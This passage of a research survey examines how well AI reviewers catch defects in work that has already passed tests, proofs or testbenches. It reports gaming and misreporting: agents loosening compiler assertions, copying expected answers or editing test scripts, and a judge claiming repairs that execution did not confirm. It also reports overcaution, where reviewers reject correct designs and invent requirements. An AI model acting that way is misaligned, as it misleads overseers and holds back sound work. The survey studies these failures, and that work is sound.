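Han and colleagues' own method doesn't rely on a model's judgment at scoring time. For each problem, they prepare a set of simpler theorems, called shadows, which together are equivalent to the intended statement. Lean then checks that the translation implies each shadow and that the shadows together imply the translation. The results matched the experts' judgments 98.8% of the time. But someone must first write a correct formal statement to build the shadows from, so the method suits benchmarks better than new theorems. Like the clinical grader with its answer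 key, the method has an advantage over the models because it starts with a correct reference.

Programs can also find some errors of meaning without a reference. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) added two such checks to a pair of model-based ones. The first looks for numbers that make a formula fail. One statement claimed, in effect, that a certain error never exceeds a constant times |z|². For an ordinary exponential function, the error is exactly |z|, so no constant is large enough as z approaches zero. The original statement was therefore false, but all the model judges had accepted the formal version because it matched the original wording.

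The other check looks for statements that are true only because their assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still works. This caught a translation that ordered a function's zeros by real part, when the source ordered them by absolute value. No list could meet all the translation's conditions. Every model judge had also accepted this translation.

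On Mei and Douglas's own test set, 15.7% of the statements that GPT-5.5 accepted were wrong, compared with 4.8% of those the combined method accepted. But the combined method also flagged 45% of the correct statements, while GPT-5.5 flagged 18%. Most of the extra flags probably didn't come from the numerical check, which performed very well on other test sets. In one set, it flagged 41 statements that were labeled correct, and all 41 had real defects.

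A model can also supply the evidence for a verdict that a program computes. In *Fyan* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a model matches each assumption and conclusion in the source with its counterpart in Lean, and code grades the whole statement by its weakest match. This method caught 78% of the mismatched statements, compared with 64% when the same model judged directly. It also raised 39 false alarms instead of eight, based on the test set's original labels. Some of those alarms may have been right, since Zhao and colleagues rechecked the labels and reclassified 56 of the 150 statements originally labeled sound as mismatched.

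### An audit after expert review

The most convincing case of added signal involves errors that nobody planted. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing the main results of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand. Mathematicians with Lean experience then reviewed every statement in depth. After this review, the team ran audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which could both read the text and test special cases in Lean.

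The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements. In seven other cases, they found that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of a logarithm, but the paper does not exclude a case where the logarithm is zero.

The models only proposed edits on a separate copy of the project, and people decided which findings were right. The paper doesn't count the false cautions, so it doesn't report the models' precision. But the findings let the team correct its mistakes before it released the statements as a benchmark for AI systems that turn published proofs into Lean.

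## Reviewers on code that passes its tests

Much of the code a reviewer reads has already passed a test suite. The reviewer can add signal about that code only if some of it is still defective. People have checked such code by hand to find out how often it is defective.

### How much the tests leave behind

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, each with tests used to decide whether an AI agent's patch (its change to the code) resolves the issue. Four maintainers of three of these projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the tests, and decided whether they would merge each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, without knowing which patches came from an AI, and accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

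That 68% is the baseline, so if the maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches, the agent's adjusted score is 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Not all of those patches were broken. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, which was that the patch didn't solve the problem, that it broke other code, or that the code was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. So fewer than half of the passing patches didn't work. Claude Opus 4 got hardly any more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures had moved from failing the tests to having only quality problems. The agents also had a single attempt and no chance to respond to comments, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

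Stricter tests give a lower figure. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that SWE-ABS, a strengthened test set, rejects 18.6% of 14,446 patches from 39 agents, all of which had passed the original tests. Tests don't measure style, so this is probably closer to the share of patches that are functionally broken, although some of the stricter tests check for behavior that the issue didn't specify.

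The results look much worse for compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to fix 229 bugs in LLVM, a widely used compiler. A patch passed if it made the bug go away and passed the existing tests for that part of the compiler, more than 700 on average. An LLVM maintainer then reviewed every passing patch. Only 21% to 42% were valid, depending on the model and the agent software. The published percentages imply that 184 of 518 passing patches were valid, so nearly two thirds were defective. Knowing only that a patch passed therefore leaves 0.94 bits of uncertainty about whether it is valid, almost as much as the 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

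Some models cheated by loosening assertions, the internal checks that stop the compiler when something has gone wrong. If a failed assertion causes the crash, loosening it makes the crash disappear. Other patches changed the wrong part of the code or bypassed the faulty component without repairing it. A bypass can leave the compiler producing correct but slower programs, which a correctness test won't detect.

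The strength of the verifier seems to matter too. When the bug made LLVM produce a wrong program, 54% of the patches that passed were valid, compared with 32% when it made LLVM crash. This may be because patches for wrong-program bugs also had to pass a tool that checks whether the optimised program still does what the original did. It's harder for an invalid patch to pass that check than to stop a crash.

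All of this depends on one expert's judgment, and the expert's standard was high. LLVM's own developers got fewer than half of their fixes for these bugs accepted without further corrections.

Code sometimes passes its tests because none of them covers the bug. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce 212 small changes to projects written in C, and inspected every result by hand. In FFmpeg, a video-processing project, all 56 of the GPT-4o changes that they could test passed. But they judged only ten of its 75 FFmpeg changes correct, so at least 46 of the 56 that passed were wrong. In eight cases GPT-4o returned the code unchanged, which is enough to pass a suite with no test for the bug. GPT-4o is an old model, but a better model's changes would be checked with the same test suites.

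Defects also survive human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. The changes that later needed fixing looked much like the rest at merge time.

### A judge with a rubric

*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can identify bad patches that pass their tests. The study used 50 bugs reported by Google's sanitizers, which are tools that watch a running program for errors such as reading memory that nothing has written to. An agent wrote 20 patches for each bug, and 504 of the 1,000 passed the test that had exposed the bug.

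For each bug, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the bug report and the correct fix to draft a rubric listing what a valid fix must do. People then edited the rubrics. Gemini judged the 504 passing patches against them and marked 219 (43%) as invalid.

That number only measures how often Gemini objected. To find out whether it was right, three of the researchers independently labelled 115 of the passing patches without seeing Gemini's verdicts, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They labelled the patches that Gemini accepted as well as those it rejected, which is what a measurement of added signal needs. The published rates imply these counts:

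| | Invalid | Valid | Chance that the patch is invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini rejects | 49 | 3 | 94% |
| Gemini accepts | 22 | 41 | 35% |

Before Gemini's verdict, a passing patch had a 62% chance of being invalid. The verdict removed 0.30 of the 0.96 bits of uncertainty about whether the patch was valid. A rejection was very informative, but an acceptance was much less so because more than a third of the accepted patches were invalid. The human raters had at first disagreed on 14 of the 22 patches that Gemini wrongly accepted.

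Gemini wrongly rejected three of the 44 valid patches. Of the full set of 219 rejections, five cited compilation errors, although the patches had compiled and passed their tests. The rubrics required a dependency that these patches didn't need.

Many of the other objections weren't about broken code. In 61% of the rejections, the patch violated a requirement in the rubric, often about style, design or memory management, but may still have fixed the bug. Another 27% of the patches hid the symptom or otherwise missed the cause, 7% were incomplete and 5.5% introduced new problems. Only about two in five objections were clearly about whether the code worked, though the split is rough because a model sorted Gemini's explanations into these groups. Somebody who cares only whether the code works would get less from this judge than the figure of 0.30 bits suggests.

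Much of the signal also came from the people who edited the rubrics. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting requirements that a correct fix didn't need to meet. The published rates allow a comparison with two cheaper methods:

| What Gemini received | Invalid patches rejected | Valid patches rejected | Added signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric edited by people | 49 of 71 | 3 of 44 | 0.30 bits |
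| Rubric as drafted | 52 of 71 | 15 of 44 | 0.11 bits |
| The correct fix and no rubric | 42 of 71 | 7 of 44 | 0.14 bits |

Even the cheaper methods relied on a known correct fix, which nobody has for a new bug. So the 0.30 bits is probably more than a reviewer of new code could provide in the same setting.

The human labels aren't a perfect standard either. The raters used the same rubrics as Gemini, so a mistake in a rubric could have misled both. Raters agreed much less without shared rubrics. In an earlier trial, three raters who each wrote their own had an agreement score of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while three new raters who shared rubrics reached 0.66. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes similar disagreement in an older experiment, where five professional developers judged each of 189 patches and were unanimous on only 118.

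### Code written to fit the tests

An agent that can see the tests may write code that passes them without solving the problem, which is a form of reward hacking. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared two ways to catch it. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, each in a folder with the test cases and the script that runs them, so an agent could copy the expected answers into its code or edit the tests.

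The first method used held-out tests. The researchers hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and flagged any solution that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. The second used a model judge, which read the problem and the final code.

On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, the GPT-5 judge caught every known case of reward hacking and wrongly flagged one legitimate program, which had an adjustable parameter. On the other nine problems, where the tests were wrong or rejected some correct answers, it missed two cases and raised two false alarms, though most of these errors were debatable. Gabor and colleagues concluded that held-out tests added very little to the judge.

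The evidence for that is thin. The 308 solutions by two agents included only 12 known cases, most of them on the nine ambiguous problems. The published percentages imply only about four on the unambiguous ones. A judge that misses half of all such cases would still catch all four one time in 16. Two of the four had also failed the visible tests, so they weren't wrong passes, and the held-out tests caught the other two.

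People reviewed 27 problems that at least one method had flagged, spot-checked a few of the remaining solutions and assumed that the rest were legitimate, so a case that got past every method doesn't count as a miss.

The better evidence of added signal comes from shortcuts, which Gabor and colleagues count separately from reward hacking. One kind of shortcut computes the answer for small inputs and prints 0 for large ones, because 0 is usually right. Three shortcut solutions by Claude Code passed every test, visible and hidden. People reviewed solutions with perfect test results if GPT-5 had flagged them as shortcuts, so these three were probably found through its flags. Three is a very small number, but hidden tests of the same kind as the visible ones had failed to find these defects.

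The held-out tests did flag four honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. These are false alarms in a study of reward hacking, but they are useful to anyone who just wants working code, because the code was wrong. Conversely, Google's agent once edited the test script even though its solution was correct. A flag on that run would be right about the agent's behaviour but wrong about its code. Which check adds more signal therefore depends on whether the goal is to detect cheating or to find out whether the code works.

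Contest programs are also short. Gabor and colleagues point to another benchmark on which model judges did substantially worse with SWE-bench's larger codebases.

### Ninety patches that passed

Shen and colleagues tested reviewers on those larger codebases. They took 90 AI-written patches for Django, a framework for building websites, all of which had passed the SWE-bench tests. They labeled 55 wrong and 35 correct by running the stricter SWE-ABS tests and then checking every patch against written rules. Three Claude 5.5 models then reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort. The models could read the issue and the repository and run code, but they didn't have those tests or the official fix.

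| Reviewer | Wrong patches rejected, low effort | Wrong patches rejected, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 18 of 55 | 30 of 55 | 2 of 35 | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 19 of 55 | 28 of 55 | 3 of 35 | $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 12 of 55 | 27 of 55 | 4 of 35 | $0.008 |

The reviewers did add signal, but even the best of them accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches. The sample contains far more wrong patches than usual. According to the SWE-ABS tests, about 17% of the Django patches that pass the original tests are wrong. At that rate, about two thirds of Opus's rejections would be right, and 9% of the patches it accepts would be wrong, compared with 17% before review. Its verdicts would remove about 0.15 of the 0.65 bits of uncertainty about whether a patch is correct.

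The reviewers' comments sometimes identified defects that their verdicts didn't reflect. Across all models and settings, they accepted a wrong patch 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the feedback named the defect that made the patch wrong. Including rejections, they named the defect in 257 of 495 reviews of wrong patches (52%) but rejected the patch in only 205 (41%). A system that reports every caution would keep the 111 findings that an accept-or-reject verdict loses. These findings resemble the nine contradictions that models detected and then ignored in Ghafouri's clinical study. However, Shen and colleagues didn't analyse the comments on correct patches that the reviewers accepted. If those comments raise as many specific concerns, the cautions are much less useful.

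A reviewer may describe a defect and still accept the patch because it decided that the issue didn't require the missing behaviour. Shen and colleagues had a Claude model check whether the issue required the tested behaviour for each wrong patch. The model found that the issue clearly required it in only six cases and didn't require it in 32. Opus at high effort rejected five of the six, but only 15 of the 32. These results make the reviewer look better than the overall figures do, though six patches are very few and no person confirmed the sorting. Shen and colleagues also work on a tool that uses AI review, and they changed 11 labels after the reviews were in. The main comparisons between effort settings came out the same with the original labels.

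Familiarity with the project didn't seem to help. Given only the text of an issue, Opus could reproduce all the new lines of the official fix for 38 of 67 issues, presumably because it had seen them in training. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it could fully reproduce, compared with 31% for the others. It may have been comparing the patch with the memorized fix and accepting anything similar. But those issues may also be harder to review, so this is only a correlation.

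Telling a reviewer that the tests passed is unlikely to help it distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones when every patch it reads has passed. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) mentions an experiment in which this information had no significant effect on two model judges. A reviewer needs evidence that differs among passing patches, such as the result of running the code on an input that the test suite doesn't cover.

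Figures like these may also go out of date as coding agents improve. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three fixed judges review patches from 35 coding agents for the same 250 SWE-bench issues. The judges accepted a larger share of the failed patches from more capable agents. A verifier would have rejected these patches anyway because they failed their tests. But if stronger agents also write more convincing incorrect patches that pass their tests, a reviewer's miss rate on last year's patches will underestimate its miss rate on this year's.

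### Using tests or models as the answer key

Some studies can't show that reviewers add signal beyond tests because they use test results as the ground truth. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026), one model explored a repository and wrote criteria, and a second model used them to score patches without running them. When one patch passed its tests and another patch for the same task failed them, the passing patch scored higher about 83% of the time.

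This is useful when there are no tests, which is the case the method is meant for, but it doesn't measure what a reviewer adds to existing tests. If test results are the answer key, a reviewer that repeats every test verdict, like Reviewer B, would get a perfect score, and each correct objection to a passing patch would count as a mistake. Gerek and colleagues write that their results establish nothing about whether a patch meets its requirements beyond agreement with the tests.

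*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) examined patches from a sample of 100 tasks that passed the tests but scored badly on a model-written rubric. The paper reports that 54% of the rubric's objections were useful, for example because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual case, while 46% were redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise misguided.

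However, GPT-5 both graded the patches against the rubric and sorted the resulting objections. It could consult the official fix and the tests when sorting, which should help. But if it misread the same code the same way both times, it would count an unfounded objection as useful. The sorting isn't necessarily biased in the reviewer's favor, and GPT-5 did dismiss nearly half of the objections. Without human labels, nobody can tell how far off the 54% is or in which direction. The same is true of the 219 rejections in the sanitizer study, except for those in the labelled sample.

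Having people check a reviewer's objections would measure only its precision. To count the bad code that passed its tests and that the reviewer missed, people also have to label the passing code that drew no objection, as Shi and colleagues did. The maintainers' decisions on SWE-bench patches and the expert's decisions on LLVM patches are also labels of this kind, made without any model reviewer's involvement. Running a reviewer on those patches would measure its added signal by the standards of people who maintain the code.

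## Wrong cautions and the demand for evidence

The main objection to model reviewers is that they flag so much sound work that people stop reading their cautions. This is especially harmful in a caution-only system, where unread cautions have no effect. In the invented example, Reviewer A raised 62 cautions on passed outputs, of which 24 were right. If engineers tired of the 38 wrong ones and read only one caution in four, A would catch about six bad outputs instead of 24, although its measured recall would be the same.

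### Correct designs that reviewers reject

Engineers write chip designs as code, in languages such as Verilog, and simulate them against a testbench, which is a test suite for hardware. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, collected 114 pairs of small designs. Both designs in a pair had the same specification, but one passed its testbench and the other failed. Most of the faults were real mistakes by code-writing models. Twelve models then judged each design separately, without running anything.

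| Reviewer | Faulty designs accepted | Correct designs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Llama was the only model that missed more than 3.5% of the bugs. Together the 12 models accepted 59 faulty designs and rejected 325 correct ones. If each model rejected correct work at the same rate in the invented example, Claude Haiku 5.5 would raise about 13 false cautions on the 760 sound outputs that pass, and GPT-4.1 would raise about 450. So the objection is very strong against some reviewers and barely applies to others. The designs were at most 134 lines long, though, and most came from a public benchmark that the models may have seen in training, so even the best reviewers might do worse on a real chip.

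Some reviewers misapplied Verilog's rules, such as those for how many bits a result has. Others invented requirements about timing or coding style, or objected to legal syntax. Even a correct rejection could come with a false explanation. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a design with a faulty reset, but cited legal syntax as the error and never mentioned the reset. Mahmud's main scores count that as a bug caught, though it would be useless as a caution because it sends the engineer to the wrong line.

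The most effective remedy was to make the model give its reason before its verdict. Mahmud's standard format put the verdict first, and Gemma 4 once marked a design "correct" and then explained why it was buggy. Reversing the order and telling the model to trace the logic step by step raised the accuracy of three weaker models by 11 to 16 points, mostly by reducing wrong rejections. Reversing the order alone raised accuracy by 8 points on average, while asking for the trace after the verdict produced no gain.

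Repeating the review with the same model didn't help, because 93–94% of designs got the same verdict all five times. A majority vote of three models from different companies was right 97.4% of the time, the same as Claude Haiku 5.5 on its own. Mahmud suggests simulating the designs that reviewers disagree on, but didn't test this.

Every faulty design in the main test failed its testbench, so the test can't show whether reviewers catch wrong passes. It does contain some accidental evidence about wrong fails. Mahmud removed six of the original 120 pairs because the "faulty" design was sound and had failed only because of simulation quirks. Reviewers had correctly accepted those six designs in 59 of 72 reviews. A reviewer that can only list defects has no way to report that the verifier failed a sound design.

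### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found the same tendency in reviews of Python code. Five models, all now old, judged correct and buggy solutions to more than 700 programming tasks. On one set of short exercises, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no. It rejected 59% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73% when it had to explain and propose a fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate rose from 26% to 36%.

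This seems to contradict Mahmud's result, but Jin and Chen's prompts all asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not have affected the verdict. The request itself must have made the models stricter, perhaps because asking for a fix suggests that something needs fixing. A caution-only reviewer gets a similar request, since it is asked only to list defects. Its prompt should probably make clear that an empty list is acceptable.

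Of 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections, 48% claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which it would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. Few were about style or speed.

Jin and Chen therefore built a filter that tests a complaint by running the reviewer's own fix. When a reviewer rejects a program and proposes a fix, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. What happens next depends on the results:

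- If both versions pass and behave the same way, the fix was unnecessary and the filter drops the complaint.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the filter also drops the complaint.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the complaint stands.
- If both fail, the reviewer gets up to two more attempts, and the complaint stands if they settle nothing.

On the short exercises, the filter cut the average share of correct programs rejected from 55% to 16%. The share of buggy programs accepted rose from 3.7% to 4.6%.

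That is a large improvement, but most of it probably comes from the benchmark's tests. The correct programs are the benchmark's own reference solutions, so running the tests should have rejected almost none of them. The experiment doesn't show that a reviewer with this filter beats a test suite alone. For code that has already passed its tests, only GPT-4o's extra tests are new, and the filter keeps a correct complaint only if one of them exposes the bug. Some of the extra tests were probably wrong, which would help explain why the filter still rejected 16% of the correct programs.

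### What a failing test proves

A reviewer could back up a caution with a test that the output fails. One failure proves a defect if the test's expected answer is correct, but a pass shows only that the output works in that case.

Suppose a generated test fails on a share t of defective outputs and a share u of sound ones. A failure multiplies the odds of a defect by t/u, and a pass multiplies them by (1−t)/(1−u). If t is 40% and u is 2%, a failure multiplies the odds by 20 and a pass by 0.61. If 5% of the outputs that passed the deterministic verifiers are defective, a failing test raises the chance of a defect to 51%, while a passing test lowers it only to 3.1%.

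Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, looked for this kind of evidence by having six older or smaller models review patches by GPT-5.4. Given an organised but unchecked list of what a patch might have left out, GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the defective patches and 62% of the acceptable ones. Given the results of the official tests, it judged all 122 patches correctly, but those tests also defined which patches counted as defective, so the results already contained the answer. The smallest reviewer, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, sometimes misread the test results, and Guo and colleagues recommend letting a program act on clear results directly.

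A real project has no official tests for a new bug, so Guo and colleagues also had a model write a test for each patch. They kept a test only if it failed on the unpatched code, which suggests that it checks for the missing behaviour, and then ran it on the patched code. Rejecting a patch that still failed its test was right 82% of the time, but accepting one that passed was right only 30% of the time.

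These figures don't strongly support the asymmetry. About 70% of the patches that changed any code were defective, so rejecting every patch would have been right about 70% of the time, and accepting every patch about 30%. A passing test therefore added no information, and a failing one raised the chance of a defect only from 70% to 82%. The published figures also imply that only about 11 tests failed, nine of them correctly, and about ten passed, which is too few to establish even that small difference.

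The case for giving failures more weight therefore rests on logic, and it depends on generated tests rarely failing sound code. If that condition holds, the asymmetry favours limiting the reviewer to cautions. The reviewer then needs to show only one failure, rather than prove that an output is sound, which a few passing tests can't do. Anyone who doubts a caution can rerun the test. A person can also inspect the test before the caution counts against the patch, which helps because about two of the 11 failing tests in this experiment were wrong.

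The experiment gives a better reason to ask for evidence. The full system rejected 21 acceptable patches, and the small Llama model decided 19 of those cases because no automatic check had settled them. Guo and colleagues had allowed the model to answer "uncertain", but it did so for only 13 of the 85 patches it received.

### Claims that nobody ran

Generated tests often fail correct code. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) studied SWE-bench tasks whose tests accept a wrong patch. A model wrote new tests to block these patches, and Rajan ran each test on the project's own fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (62%) failed the correct fix. Some of those 65 imported a file from the wrong place, and others expected the opposite of the documented behaviour.

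A model judge then read the tests and decided which ones would block the wrong patch. A test does this only if the correct fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. Rajan could check this by running both patches against the test. Of the 61 "blocks" verdicts that this check could settle, 31 were right. In the other 30, the correct fix failed the test 14 times and both patches passed it 16 times. In runs that first discarded tests the correct fix failed, the judge was right in 26 of 42 cases.

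In the run without that step, the judge reported that seven of eight tasks were repaired, but execution confirmed only one. The first version of the study, from June 2026, relied on the judge and reported that nine of 11 tasks were repaired. Eight tasks is a small sample, but the judge was right about half the time when predicting what a program would do, and Rajan could run the program instead.

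A system should therefore run any test that comes with a caution before showing the caution to anyone. This removes claims about failures that never happen, but it can't remove tests that expect the wrong answer. Rajan could detect those because each task came with a correct fix. Nobody has such a fix when a reviewer objects to new code, so a person still has to decide whether the test expects the right answer.

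Even real differences in behaviour are often harmless. In another part of the study, Rajan compared 873 patches that had passed their tests with the correct fixes, and 169 behaved differently on a case described in the issue. A model read the evidence and judged 60 of these to be wrong fixes, 91 to be harmless (for example, because only the order or formatting differed) and 18 to be unclear. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 but called another 32 wrong. No person labelled the cases, so the true number is uncertain, but running the code didn't by itself show which patches were wrong.

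### Evidence for complaints about text

A news summary can't be run like code, so the nearest equivalent to a failing test is a passage in the source that contradicts it. A reviewer can cite that passage only if it has seen the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed to one that gave a price range per square foot.

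In that example the missing source hid an error, but on news summaries it mainly caused false alarms. Giving the judge the source article reduced the share of correct sentences it flagged from 80% to 31%, and the share of wrong sentences it flagged from 93% to 84%.

A more expensive judge didn't make up for a missing source. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong claims flagged and the share of correct claims left alone, so guessing scores 50%. The judges scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it.

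Extra material can also make the judge flag more correct sentences. When it received a correct human-written summary along with the article, it flagged 70% of the correct sentences, up from 31% with the article alone. Kumar and colleagues think it flagged true statements that the human summary had left out. On questions with a single right answer, however, a reference answer improved the judge's accuracy.

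Kumar and colleagues also tested the demand for evidence directly by numbering the source's sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint. False complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, so more than four fifths of them remained. Recall fell by only half a point.

They then measured what happens when a system acts on wrong complaints. Two small models had written answers that met 84% of the constraints in their instructions, such as a word limit. When the models revised these answers using reports from a judge that had seen only the answers, the share fell to 70%. It rose to 87% when they were simply told to revise, and to 90% when they were given an exact list of the failures. A judge that hasn't read the instructions is an extreme case, but hiding only the constraints from the judge did nearly as much damage. False cautions can therefore be worse than no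 review if an AI agent acts on every caution, even though they leave the original verdict unchanged.

The theory behind the study did poorly. Kumar and colleagues, who work at the company Hosho, recorded 83 specific predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the standard they had set. But the measurements don't depend on the theory.

### Patch review in the Linux kernel

There are few measurements of how people respond to advisory comments. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after about half of the reviewer's comments, but the share of comments that were right could be higher or lower, because people can act on a wrong comment or ignore a right one. Linux developers have less precise figures, but they have argued in public about what to do with a reviewer that is often wrong.

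In March 2026 Roman Gushchin announced Sashiko, a system of AI agents that reviews proposed changes to the Linux kernel. LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* describes how a discussion of a routine clean-up then turned into a dispute. Andrew Morton, who maintains the memory-management code, wanted authors to respond to Sashiko's feedback and wrote that he would not merge a set of patches until its authors had resolved or convincingly refuted every question Sashiko raised. Under that rule, a caution blocks a patch until somebody answers it.

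Lorenzo Stoakes, who helps maintain the same code, called the rule "absurd" in *mm/huge_memory* (2026), the email thread where Morton announced it. He put Sashiko's hit rate at about 50%. His main concern was the workload, because Sashiko can produce comments indefinitely while people have to spend time refuting each wrong one. He still wanted maintainers to use the tool as an aid. A few days earlier, in *Re: Introduce Sashiko* (2026), he had written that he was going to fix some bugs it had reported in his own patches.

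Morton replied that a 50% hit rate was plenty to justify checking the comments, and that merging less code with fewer bugs would be a good trade. They roughly agreed on the precision, but disagreed about how much harm the checking would avoid and how much extra work it would take, much of which Stoakes and his colleagues would have to do. Gushchin thought it was reasonable to demand answers to the most severe comments, but not to all of them.

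The hit rate is uncertain. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) notes that Morton also cited a figure of about 60%, but Stoakes objected that this counted reviews, not comments. If every review made two comments, and 60% of reviews had one comment that identified a real bug while the rest had none, only 30% of the comments would be right.

The same analysis used text patterns to sort 466 of Sashiko's findings, without measuring whether they were correct. About 9% concerned older bugs that the patch author hadn't introduced. These findings were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they took up 28% of the text on average. A correct caution can still be a burden if it reaches the wrong person. Sending such findings to whoever maintains the code would be an easy improvement.

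The developers of ext4, a Linux file system, introduced Sashiko more gradually. According to *Re: Stop false review statements* (Tso, 2026), they first sent its reviews only to each patch's author and the maintainer. People found the false alarms tolerable, so the developers decided to copy the reviews to the whole mailing list. Tso gives no figures, but a team can learn a lot about a reviewer from a trial like this before many people have a reason to ignore it.

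Sashiko seems to find bugs that people miss. In *False positive identification rate*, a reader's comment on LWN, Paf (2026) says that in testing, Sashiko caught about half of the bugs that people had merged and later had to fix. Another reader replied that this wouldn't help if convincing false alarms led developers to add new bugs. Paf thought that risk was overblown, having never seen Sashiko firmly call something a bug and be wrong.

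Neither reader had data on how often developers add bugs this way. But *Neat* (calvinowens, 2026), another comment on the article, describes a milder version of the problem. Sashiko correctly found a case that the developer had overlooked, but it also misled the developer by proposing some confusing solutions. A failing test would have shown the bug without suggesting how to fix it.

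## Whether a reviewer should be able to overturn a verdict

If a reviewer can only add cautions to a verdict, a mistaken caution wastes time, but if it could change the verdict, the same mistake would release a defective output or hold back a sound one.

The argument against letting a reviewer overturn a fail has three premises: a fail is good evidence of a defect, a reviewer makes mistakes and an author can persuade it to change its verdict, and a wrong pass does more harm than a delay. If all three hold, overturning a fail replaces good evidence with worse evidence and produces the more harmful error.

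Suppose a reviewer reads the 200 fails in the invented example, of which 190 are defective and ten are sound, and judges 90% of each group correctly. It would release nine sound outputs and 19 defective ones. This is worthwhile only if holding back a sound output is more than twice as bad as releasing a defective one. If 100 of the 200 fails were sound, the same reviewer would release 90 sound outputs and ten defective ones, which is worthwhile unless releasing a defective output is more than nine times as bad as holding back a sound one. The case for letting a reviewer overturn fails therefore depends heavily on how many of them are wrong.

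### How often a fail is wrong

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose these problems because its o3 model didn't consistently solve them in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out.

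One problem asks for a diagramming tool to show Python's type hints. The project's own fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. If a solution shows the hints correctly but gives its function a different name, the test file crashes on import and the solution fails.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of those tasks, though, have tests that are too lax and accept incorrect solutions.

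Both audits count flawed problems rather than incorrect fail verdicts. A test that is too strict also fails plenty of bad code, and the 138 problems were the ones most likely to be flawed. Finding out how often a fail verdict is wrong requires checking the failed solutions.

*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often security tests wrongly accept or reject code. It used 2,450 working solutions by coding agents, of which 1,815 had a security hole and 635 were secure. Tests written by the projects' developers rejected 98.3% of the vulnerable solutions, but also 16.7% of the secure ones. Most of these wrongful rejections came from tests that required a detail of the original fix. AI-written tests that checked whether an attack succeeded rejected 98.6% of the vulnerable solutions and only 2.8% of the secure ones.

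About 94% of the developers' fails were right, so the premise holds in this sample. But three quarters of the solutions were vulnerable. If the tests' error rates stayed the same while agents improved, a fail would become much weaker evidence:

| Share of solutions that are vulnerable | Developers' tests: chance that a fail is right | AI-written tests: chance that a fail is right |
|---|---|---|
| 74% (as in the study) | 94% | 99% |
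| 10% | 40% | 80% |
| 1% | 6% | 26% |

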